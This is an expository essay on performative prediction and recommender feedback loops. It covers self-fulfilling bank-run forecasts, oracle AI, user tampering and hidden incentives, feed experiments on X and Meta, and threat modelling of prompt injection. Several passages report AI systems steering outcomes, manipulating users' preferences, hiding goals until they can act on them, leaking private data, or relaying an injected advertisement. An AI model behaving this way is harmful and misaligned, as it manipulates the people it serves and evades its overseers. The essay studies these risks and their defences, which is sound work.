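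Sometimes people's response to a forecast changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a school gives extra help only to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%. If each student has a 60% chance with help and a 40% chance without it, any single forecast will be wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can handle such jumps by choosing at random between nearby forecasts, and that it can learn to do so efficiently. In this school, it would randomly give half the students a forecast of 49.9% and the other half 50%. About half of all the students would then graduate, as predicted, but the school would be giving help to students at random.

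### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo and three colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020 and named it performative prediction. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed source. In their framework, the data depend on which model is in use. Let θ stand for a model's settings, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using the model with those settings. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on data from D. There are then two ways for a model to be the best:

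- A model with settings θ\* is **performatively stable** if no other settings θ give a lower Risk(θ, D(θ\*)). It is the best model for the data that its own use produces.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if its settings give the lowest possible Risk(θ, D(θ)). This test judges each model on the data that its own use would produce.

In the bank example, the model has only one setting, the forecast q. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't.

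| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.154 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The 50% forecast is stable because half the banks have runs when it is issued. It also has the highest expected error of any forecast. Forecasts of 0% and 100% tie for the lowest, although a 0% forecast leads to about 10 runs per 100 banks and a 100% forecast leads to about 90. Perdomo constructs a more extreme case in which a calibrated forecast close to 50% has an expected error of about 0.25, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would have an expected error of 0.01.

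Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce error. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means changing the data into something easier to predict. In the bank example, switching the forecast from 50% to 100% is pure steering. On the data that the 50% forecast produced, a 100% forecast would have an error of 0.5, twice as high as before. The error falls to 0.10 only because customers react to the new forecast.

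### What repeated retraining does

Companies commonly deal with changing data by retraining their models. Suppose the newspaper publishes the historical rate of 10%, counts the runs that follow, publishes the new rate, and repeats the process. Its forecasts will rise from 10% to 18%, 24.4% and 29.5%, reaching about 46% after ten rounds and approaching 50%. Each forecast matches the rate of runs that followed the previous one, but publishing them makes runs much more common.

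Perdomo and his colleagues proved in 2020 that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

The three symbols have the following meanings:

- **ε**, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that the points must move to turn one into the other.
- **γ** measures how sharply the error curve bends upwards around its lowest point. If γ is large, the data pin down the best settings firmly.
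- **β** limits how much the slope of the error curve can change when a data point moves by one unit.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ε × β / γ. With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. In the bank example, the chance of a run changes by 0.8 points for each point of change in the forecast, so ε is 0.8 and the gap to 50% shrinks by a fifth each round.

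The theorem guarantees that the forecasts will settle, but not that the result will be good. If the condition fails, the forecasts may never settle, or the result may depend on where they start.

### When several forecasts would come true

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank whose customers react less evenly. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. If the newspaper keeps updating its forecast, a forecast that starts slightly below 60% will drift down to 10%, and one that starts slightly above 60% will drift up to 90%.

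At a self-fulfilling forecast p, a run happens with probability p and gives an error of (1 − p)². Otherwise the error is p². The expected squared error is therefore

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p × (1 − p).

The expected squared error of a self-fulfilling forecast is 0.25 at 50%, but only 0.0475 at 5% or 95%, because near-certain outcomes are easier to predict. For the bank with three self-fulfilling forecasts, the error is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, under which the bank will probably survive, to the 90% forecast. If the highest self-fulfilling forecast were 95%, it would be the most accurate of the three, and issuing it would make a run almost certain.

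Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when it does, every strictly proper rule can give the best expected score to an inaccurate forecast, even if exactly one possible forecast would be accurate if made. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differed from the true probabilities by an average of 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of five numbers. The simulated reactions to forecasts were random and very simple, so this figure is a poor guide to the size of errors in real forecasts.

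Changing the scoring rule helps only in limited cases. When an event has two possible outcomes, such as a bank run or no run, some rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can always do this. Even the two-outcome rules that work make the reward for accuracy vary enormously. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. These rules also favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast.

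Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also consider changing how the forecaster learns. At each step, training treats the latest outcomes as fixed and adjusts only the forecast to match them, as in repeated retraining. The forecaster may then end up at any of several self-fulfilling forecasts, depending on where it started rather than on which one scores best. This removes the reward for steering, but it doesn't protect the bank's customers if the first forecast happens to be 65%.

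### Oracle AI

Researchers who worry about very capable AI have long considered building systems that only answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) call such a system an oracle AI and conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, their paper discusses physical isolation, which questions might be safe to ask, and the possibility that an oracle would manipulate its users.

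Isolating an oracle cannot remove the effects of its answers. An oracle with its own goals might try to persuade its users to give it more power. The bank forecaster can cause harm without goals or persuasive skill, just by publishing a number.

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

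1. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody can see yet.
2. A random process decides whether to hide the answer, for example in 1% of cases.
3. If the answer stays hidden, a computer later compares it with what happened and scores the oracle.
4. Otherwise people read the answer, and the oracle receives no score for it.

The oracle is scored only on answers that people have not read, so it cannot improve its score by changing their behaviour. In the first bank example it would answer 10%, the chance of a run if its forecast stays hidden. But the method wastes a lot of information. If 1% of answers are hidden, only those answers help to train the oracle, and users must do without them even if one is an urgent warning. If several oracles answer related questions, hiding just one oracle's answer may not be enough, because people can still react to the others.

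Heitzig objects that a counterfactual question describes the wrong world, because it assumes nobody will learn the answer, which is false once someone reads it. After the newspaper publishes 10%, the chance of a run is 18%, and a customer who wants to know whether the bank will survive the week needs that second figure. But a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know the risk without treatment, which is closer to the counterfactual answer. In the bank example, the inaccurate 10% forecast also does much less damage than the accurate 50% one, with 18 runs per 100 banks instead of 50.

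### Whether training rewards steering

Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is about whether a machine that can predict almost anything might learn to make its own predictions come true. Whether training encourages this depends largely on which outcomes developers use to judge the predictor.

A predictor trained only on a fixed set of past events cannot improve its score by steering outcomes, because no forecast made today can change whether a bank failed in 2008. Language models are first trained this way, to predict existing text. Repeated retraining lets earlier forecasts influence later data, but each round still treats the outcomes as fixed. In the first bank example, this process leads to a forecast of 50%, which has the worst expected score, so the forecaster is not steering to improve its accuracy.

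Steering does increase a predictor's reward if developers reward it for accuracy on events that happen after people have read its forecasts. An algorithm that tried different forecasts and kept whichever scored best would move the bank forecaster's prediction from 50% to 0% or 100%.

Developers may also accidentally reward steering when they choose between versions of a model. Suppose the newspaper tries two versions of its forecaster on 100 banks each. The first publishes 50% for every bank. The second has a bug that rounds this up to 100%. The first version has an average error of 0.25, and about 50 of its banks suffer runs. The second has an average error of 0.10, and about 90 of its banks suffer runs. If the editor keeps the more accurate version, the newspaper will adopt the bug, although neither the editor nor the software aimed to cause runs.

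Experiments with simple learning systems support this concern. In 2020 David Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer process that selected systems by performance sometimes led those systems to exploit their influence on their own future data. The experiments used small artificial environments, so they don't show how often selection has this effect in commercial products. Recommender systems have a similar incentive to shift their users' preferences.

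*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors, in which one predictor gains only what another loses. A forecast that makes an event easier for both to predict gives neither an advantage. This could reduce the incentive to steer events when developers have to score forecasts against live outcomes.

A capable predictor might also acquire goals during training, even if nothing rewarded them. This is harder to test for, because a predictor hiding a goal might behave well until it had a chance to pursue it.

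### The disinterested predictor

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a predictor without goals of its own, and the 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor develops that proposal. One obstacle is that much of what people write expresses goals, and a model that imitates the text may imitate the goals too. Bengio and colleagues would therefore rewrite the training data so that most sentences become records of who said what. The predictor then has to explain why a person wrote "I must not be shut down", rather than learn to write such sentences itself.

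The ban on rewarding the predictor for the effects of its forecasts also bars developers from choosing between versions of it by those effects, so they can't repeat the editor's mistake in the newspaper example. Developers could include later events in the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations. The data would also need to include which forecasts people had read. Otherwise the future predictor might treat the effect of an earlier forecast as evidence that the banks had always been weak.

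The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If all possible predictors are sorted into groups with similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

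The proof is short if C and R are small, so the argument depends mainly on those two assumptions. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because these harms would require many coordinated errors. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training favors harmful predictors. They acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate either number in practice. Researchers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error, but a failed search would not prove that R is small.

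In one of the paper's examples, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To seriously harm 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If each of these 10,000 errors had an independent 1% chance of occurring, the chance of making them all would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. According to the paper, the theorem does not assume independence, and real errors would probably not be independent. A predictor that fails to recognise one kind of cruel remark might approve it for every user. R could therefore be vastly higher than 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

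The paper's wider safety argument also depends on the assumption, separate from the theorem, that an ideal predictor with the same data and unlimited computing power would keep the harm below the agreed limit. The theorem does not show that the data contain enough information to recognise every danger, and it covers a single predictor, not several that influence one another. The design is incomplete because the paper gives requirements for rewriting the training data but no finished method.

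### Checking a forecast before publication

The theorem's argument about coordinated errors offers little protection against a bank run, because one honest forecast can start it. The design's guardrail is more relevant. Before each answer is released, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if people see the answer and how likely it is if they don't. In the first bank example, publishing the 50% forecast raises the odds of a run ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. A guardrail set to allow only a smaller increase would withhold the forecast.

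This works only if someone has listed bank runs as a harm and the predictor correctly estimates how customers will react. Withholding a forecast may also affect customers. If the newspaper publishes a forecast for every bank each week and then leaves one out, customers may assume that bank is about to fail. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis.

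If each of several forecasts would come true if released, the software that releases the answers must choose between them by written rules that outsiders can audit. The rules may favour the least harmful forecast, which would be 10% for the bank with three such forecasts. This still steers the outcome, but towards a purpose that people have chosen openly.

Heitzig prefers a rule that leaves no choice between forecasts. The oracle would report a range. One end is the chance of the event if the oracle gives no answer. The other is the self-fulfilling forecast that repeated updating would reach from that starting point. For the first bank, the answer would be "10% to 50%". Whichever number in this range customers act on, the true chance will also fall within it. For example, if they act on 10%, the chance is 18%. The proof of this rule assumes that the chance of the event changes smoothly with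 the forecast and never falls as the forecast rises. It also assumes that the reaction to a range is no weaker than the weakest reaction to a single number within it, and no stronger than the strongest.

A range can leave out important possibilities. If the bank with three self-fulfilling forecasts had a 30% chance of a run without any forecast, the answer would be "10% to 30%", even though a forecast of 90% could also come true. Heitzig offers a wider version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but here it would be "10% to 90%", which would do little to help anyone decide whether to move their savings.

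### Steering and unintended influence

Steering occurs when a system, or the process that trains or selects it, favours a forecast because of its effects. Unintended influence is any effect a forecast has without such a preference. The forecaster that publishes 50% isn't steering, but it still causes about 40 extra runs per 100 banks. Most of the proposals deal only with steering.

| Proposal | Effect on steering | Effect on unintended influence |
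|---|---|---|
| Treat outcomes as fixed during training | Removes the reward for it | None, and repeated retraining can make it worse |
| Score only hidden answers | Removes the reward for it | None once people read an answer |
| Zero-sum competition | Reduces the reward for it | None |
| Disinterested training | Makes it unlikely if the theorem's assumptions hold | None without the guardrail |
| Guardrail | Can block harmful answers | Can block harmful answers |
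| Report a range by a fixed rule | Removes the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts | Leaves it in place deliberately |

Changing how people react may be the most effective way to reduce unintended influence, and it requires no change to the AI. If the chance of a run is a + b × q, where q is the forecast, the self-consistent forecast is a / (1 − b). Suppose the government insures deposits, so that customers have less reason to panic and b falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The self-consistent forecast then falls from 50% to 12.5%, even though a, the bank's underlying risk, is still 10%.

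The forecaster could also send its warning privately to a regulator, who might lend the bank money before customers became alarmed. Fewer banks would fail, but customers with uninsured savings would miss a warning they could have used. Anyone who learned of the forecast could also withdraw their money before other customers did.

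## Recommenders that change what people want and believe

A recommender predicts what people will respond to and shows them those things first. Its predictions can be performative, like a forecast of a bank run, but they change the user's own tastes and opinions. Few people scroll far down the list, and they can't click on posts they don't see, so the ranking affects what they choose even though the system only makes suggestions that they can ignore.

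The system and its user influence each other in a loop:

1. The system estimates how likely the user is to respond to each available post and puts the most promising ones at the top.
2. The user looks at some of these posts and clicks on a few.
3. The system learns from the clicks and adjusts the next ranking.
4. Meanwhile, the posts change the user, who may take up a new interest, believe a new claim or follow a new account.

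Developers design the first three steps, but the fourth happens even if nobody designs it. Developers can't see the fourth step directly in the click data, because a click looks the same whether the recommender has discovered an interest or created one.

### Twenty recommendations

Suppose a video app makes 20 recommendations to one user, choosing between two topics each time. The user always has a 0.5 chance of clicking on topic B. The chance for topic A starts at 0.3 but rises by 0.05 each time the app shows it, up to a maximum of 0.9. The table compares showing only A with showing only B.

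| Step | Chance of a click on A | Total expected clicks, A only | Total expected clicks, B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 13 | 0.90 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 14.1 | 10.0 |

A system that shows whatever the user is most likely to click at each step will always show B, while one that maximises total clicks will show A, getting fewer clicks at first but more later. The second system gains 4.1 clicks, and the user becomes three times as likely to click on A. To do this, it needs only a record of which sequences of videos got the most clicks, not a concept of the user's tastes.

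If topic A is chess, the user may be glad of the new interest, but if it is conspiracy theories, the user's family may be unhappy about it. The click total is the same in both cases, so a company that makes clicks its target has the problem described by Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target.

Choosing one step at a time is not a complete safeguard either. Many recommenders occasionally show something at random to test whether people like it. If this system happened to show A five times, the chance of a click would reach 0.55, and the system would show only A from then on.

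### User tampering

Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward over many steps, which gives a recommender the same reason to prefer topic A. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for such a recommender learning to change people's opinions because this increases later engagement. Their definition compares the recommender with an imaginary version trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on what users want. The real recommender is exploiting user tampering if it would ever make a different recommendation from the imaginary one in the same situation.

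Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a simple recommender on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It recommended 30 articles to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Based on research into real social media users, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side would make users more likely to click on articles from their own.

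With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their tastes. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no such opportunity with the centrist user, so it followed that user's existing tastes.

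This strategy gained very little over a crude alternative that recommended articles at random for the first ten steps, then kept to whichever source had the best click rate. Training still repeatedly arrived at the polarising strategy. The simulation is good evidence that a recommender can discover and exploit an effect on its users, but not evidence that real people react to opposing views in this way, because Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed that reaction themselves.

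### Hidden incentives

A developer might try to prevent tampering by rewarding the system only for the next click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when this fails. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by the system's own behaviour. A news recommender could cause it by changing its readers' interests, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the system learns as though the incentive did not exist.

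One of their tests is a repeated game in which a system's reward depends on its current move and its previous one:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always scores half a point more than cooperating in the current round. But a system that always defects loses half a point every round, while one that always cooperates loses nothing. Cooperating is like showing topic A, which gets fewer clicks now but more later. Krueger and colleagues wanted a system that maximised only its score in the current round, so the correct behaviour was to defect.

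Systems with ordinary training rarely cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the systems often learned to cooperate, even though each copy still learned only from its current reward. This happened because selection favoured copies that were benefiting from their own earlier moves.

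Another system, trained without any selection, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its moves, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated on the previous move too, and this made cooperation look more rewarding than it was. Leaving the future out of a system's reward is evidently not enough to make the system ignore the future.

In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that selection made recommenders accurate sooner but changed readers' interests more. The simulated readers were designed to become more interested in a topic whenever it appeared in the top position. Those who disliked the top article visited less often, and after a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader was left. Selection increased these changes only among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, so a test on a weak early version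 could miss the problem.

### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

A company could check for these effects before releasing a recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's changing tastes and predicts how they would develop under a different recommender.

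The company also needs to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues suggest two cautious standards. One is the user's original tastes. The other is how those tastes would develop if the recommender chose at random, which they call a "natural" shift. They then measure

distance = value of the chosen items under the user's new tastes − value of the same items under the acceptable tastes.

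In the video example, showing topic A throughout earns 14.1 expected clicks under the new tastes but would have earned only 20 × 0.3 = 6 under the original tastes, a distance of 8.1. The distance for topic B is zero.

A developer can multiply the clicks that the user's original tastes would have produced by a weight w and add the result to the recommender's score. If w is 1, A scores 14.1 + 6 = 20.1 and B scores 10 + 10 = 20, so the system still changes the user's tastes. If w is 2, A scores 26.1 and B scores 30, so it does not. The method can prevent a shift, but someone has to decide how many clicks preventing it is worth.

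Carroll and colleagues tried the idea on simulated users, using both standards in the penalty. The scores below are totals over a series of recommendations, and higher is better.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under original tastes | Value under "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises each step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimises the total | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimises the total, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

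The unpenalised long-run recommender earned the most engagement by shifting users towards tastes that made them more predictable. Judged by their original tastes, the content it showed them had no value. The step-by-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty largely solved the problem, but engagement fell by 30%, which a company that sells advertising might not accept.

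These scores relied on perfect knowledge of how the simulated users worked. When Carroll and colleagues estimated this from past choices instead, some scores were very inaccurate, but the penalised recommender still did better. They deliberately chose a setting that would reward manipulation, and took their model of changing tastes from economic theory. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence real recommenders have.

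### What engagement ranking selects

Studies of real feeds can measure part of that influence. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One contained the first ten tweets from Twitter's algorithm, which predicted reactions such as replying or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. The other contained the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order.

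The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Participants felt worse about that side after reading them, by 0.17. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's, so it was not simply showing people what they would have asked for.

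The study recorded reactions to individual tweets, not lasting changes of opinion. It also made people stop and answer questions about tweets they might normally have scrolled past.

### Reordering hostile posts

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports an experiment in which researchers changed the feeds of 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 presidential campaign and measured their feelings afterwards. The 2024 version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the method. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices or hostility to the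 other party, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

The first three days provided a baseline. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants then rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in American attitudes. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range for the warming effect is 0.2 to 4.1 points.

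The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Participants who saw more hostile posts also reported more anger and sadness while using the feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Almost three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

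The experiment shows that the order of posts can change how people feel about each other. It does not measure the effect of X's own algorithm, because the researchers decided which posts to move.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In a larger experiment that tested the algorithm itself, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some participants had to change feeds and others kept their existing one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table gives the differences in percentage points between people who switched and people who did not.

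| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on every measure, while switching it off had no significant effects. Sample size cannot explain the difference, because three times as many people started with the algorithm on. On a combined measure of political attitudes, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, roughly enough to take someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change.

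The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists and far fewer by news organisations, whose share fell from 27% to 11%. Some users then followed the conservative activists it had shown them. Those accounts would still appear if the users returned to the chronological feed. Similarly, in the video example, once the user's chance of clicking on A has reached 0.9, switching the recommender off does not bring it back to 0.3.

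This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, and may be easier or harder to influence. The result also depends on X's algorithm and its owner's preferences in 2023. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues can change within weeks, while political identities may take much longer.

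### The dispute over the Meta studies

The best-known evidence against strong effects comes from Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil language, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

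Other experiments in the same project had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) states its conclusion in its title. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a statement from a New York University research centre, reports that the algorithms were extremely influential in what people experienced on the platforms, but that changing them "did not sway political attitudes".

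Critics pointed out that Facebook's algorithm was not behaving normally during the experiment, which ran from late September to late December 2020. According to University College Dublin, where one of the critics now works, Meta introduced 63 emergency changes around the start of November to make untrustworthy election news less visible. Bagchi, Grabowicz and colleagues argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the changes reduced misinformation in the group that kept the algorithm. Readers of the experiment's results might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does.

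This criticism seriously weakens the finding about untrustworthy content. It matters less for the finding about political attitudes, because the critics did not show that attitudes would have changed under the usual algorithm. But it still means the study compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook.

The X experiment suggests a more important limitation. The Meta researchers switched the algorithm off for people who had already been using it, and doing the same on X also had no effect on attitudes. These results show that a few weeks or months without the algorithm won't undo its influence, but they don't show that it never had any. Milli and colleagues add that an algorithm may encourage people to write angrier posts, which then appear in everyone's feeds. An experiment that changes only some users' feeds can't detect this.

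Experiments in which people leave a platform remove the accounts they follow as well as the recommender. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people who stopped using Facebook became less polarised. A similar study in 2020 found fewer net votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the researchers' own standard for significance.

### Other goals for ranking

A platform could rank posts by what people say they want instead of what they click on. Milli and colleagues simulated this by showing participants about 20 tweets and asking whether they wanted to see more like each one. They then built a feed from each person's ten highest-rated tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

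The researchers avoided much of this problem with a small change: when several tweets had the same rating, they chose the ones without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. They had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm, so a real platform might do better. However, platforms rarely have such ratings, because most people do not answer surveys about their feeds.

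Stated preferences are also part of the feedback loop, since a user whose interest in topic A has tripled will probably ask for more of it. Krueger and colleagues warn that a system trained on human feedback could likewise improve its score by making people easier to satisfy.

Moving hostile posts down the feed has better experimental support. In the 2024 version of the reordering study, it had no significant effect on visits, likes or reposts, though likes and reposts fell slightly and the study may have been too small to confirm a real loss. Northeastern Global News quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, as saying that concerns about censorship led them not to remove any posts. But someone still has to define hostility, and few people read a post at the bottom of a long feed.

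User controls respect people's choices but have done little so far. X offers a chronological feed, but only 24% of participants in the 2023 experiment were using it beforehand. Those who switched to it saw more news but kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. A tool that listed these accounts and offered to unfollow them might work better, although the researchers did not test one.

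Developers can also limit how far ahead a recommender optimises. This removes the direct reward for showing topic A, but companies may restore that reward when they choose between algorithms, like the editor who kept the more accurate bank forecaster. Milli and colleagues note that platforms run trials to find the ranking that best keeps users coming back.

Krueger and colleagues tried to solve this with "context swapping", which moves each copy of a system to a different environment at every step. If one copy changes its users, another copy gets the benefit, so selection is less likely to favour the first. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service. Limiting long-run optimisation may also harm users, because a system that optimises only for the next click cannot learn that clickbait eventually drives people away.

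### Whether any ranking is neutral

Some people object that blaming a recommender for influencing its users makes no sense, because every ranking does. Carroll and colleagues agree that any recommender will influence preferences to some extent. Even a chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and its content depends on who the user follows, which earlier recommendations may have influenced.

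Even random recommendations can change a user's tastes. In the video example, an app that picked topics at random would show A about ten times and raise the chance of a click on it from 0.3 to about 0.8. By the "natural" standard, most of the change would then count as acceptable. Showing only B would preserve the user's original tastes but keep them from discovering an interest they might come to enjoy.

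The objection rules out a recommender with no influence, but companies can still compare the influence of different rankings and publish the results. They can also stop rewarding systems for changing people, which Krueger and colleagues distinguish from rewarding systems for keeping people the same. A recommender whose reward doesn't depend on its users' opinions could still show someone an article that changes their mind, whereas one rewarded for preserving those opinions would have an incentive to hide it.

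## How to include these channels in a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of what could be harmed, how, and what would prevent it. Starting with what leaves the system and who receives it lets the threat model cover page requests, moving robots, alarms and rankings in the same way. Starting with the actions a program may take would reveal little about a system that only reads, watches or suggests.

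### A procedure in seven steps

1. Draw the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, advise including the parts that the designers have some control over. A school's gun-detection system therefore includes the text messages that carry its alerts, but not the police.
2. List everything that leaves the system, including requests, their timing, the load they cause, physical movement and anything shown on a screen.
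3. Name who or what receives each item and what the receiver can do. A guard can look at a picture, while a police officer can make an arrest.
4. Trace which private data and which untrusted material can influence each item.
5. Estimate the harm with every planned copy of the system running, not just one.
6. Choose a control, and a test that would show if the control had failed.
7. Record the remaining risk, who bears it and who decided to accept it.

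Source-to-sink analysis helps trace inputs, system-theoretic process analysis helps predict how people will respond, and comparing the world with and without the system helps estimate harm.

### Source-to-sink analysis

This method looks for paths from a source, which is material an attacker can influence, to a sink, which is an operation that could do damage. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) lists following a link and sending information to a third party as possible sinks. Lecture slides from UT Austin compare prompt injection to older attacks such as SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs as a command.

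A developer can list the sources and sinks and check every pair. An assistant with four sources and three sinks has 12 pairs. Adding one tool that is both a source and a sink, such as a web browser, raises the total to 20, so a review of the new tool on its own would miss most of the new paths.

Private data should count as a source even if there is no attacker. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar assistant whose user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to the user's coworkers.

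A threat model should count text on a screen as a sink. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) tested a safety filter that checks an agent's actions. The filter caught all 176 harmful scenarios in a benchmark about crimes such as hacking and harassment, but only 4 of 27 prompt injection tasks from AgentDojo. The paper attributes most of the gap to rules that did not fit AgentDojo's tools. But in one task, an attacker had planted an advertisement in a hotel description, and the agent only had to repeat it to the user, so the filter had no tool call to check.

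Source-to-sink analysis is little help in assessing load, because even legitimate requests can overload a server. It also stops at the sink, so it leaves out how people react to the output.

### STPA and people's responses

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for finding accidents that can happen even if every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's motion disabled them, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks could remove the cars.

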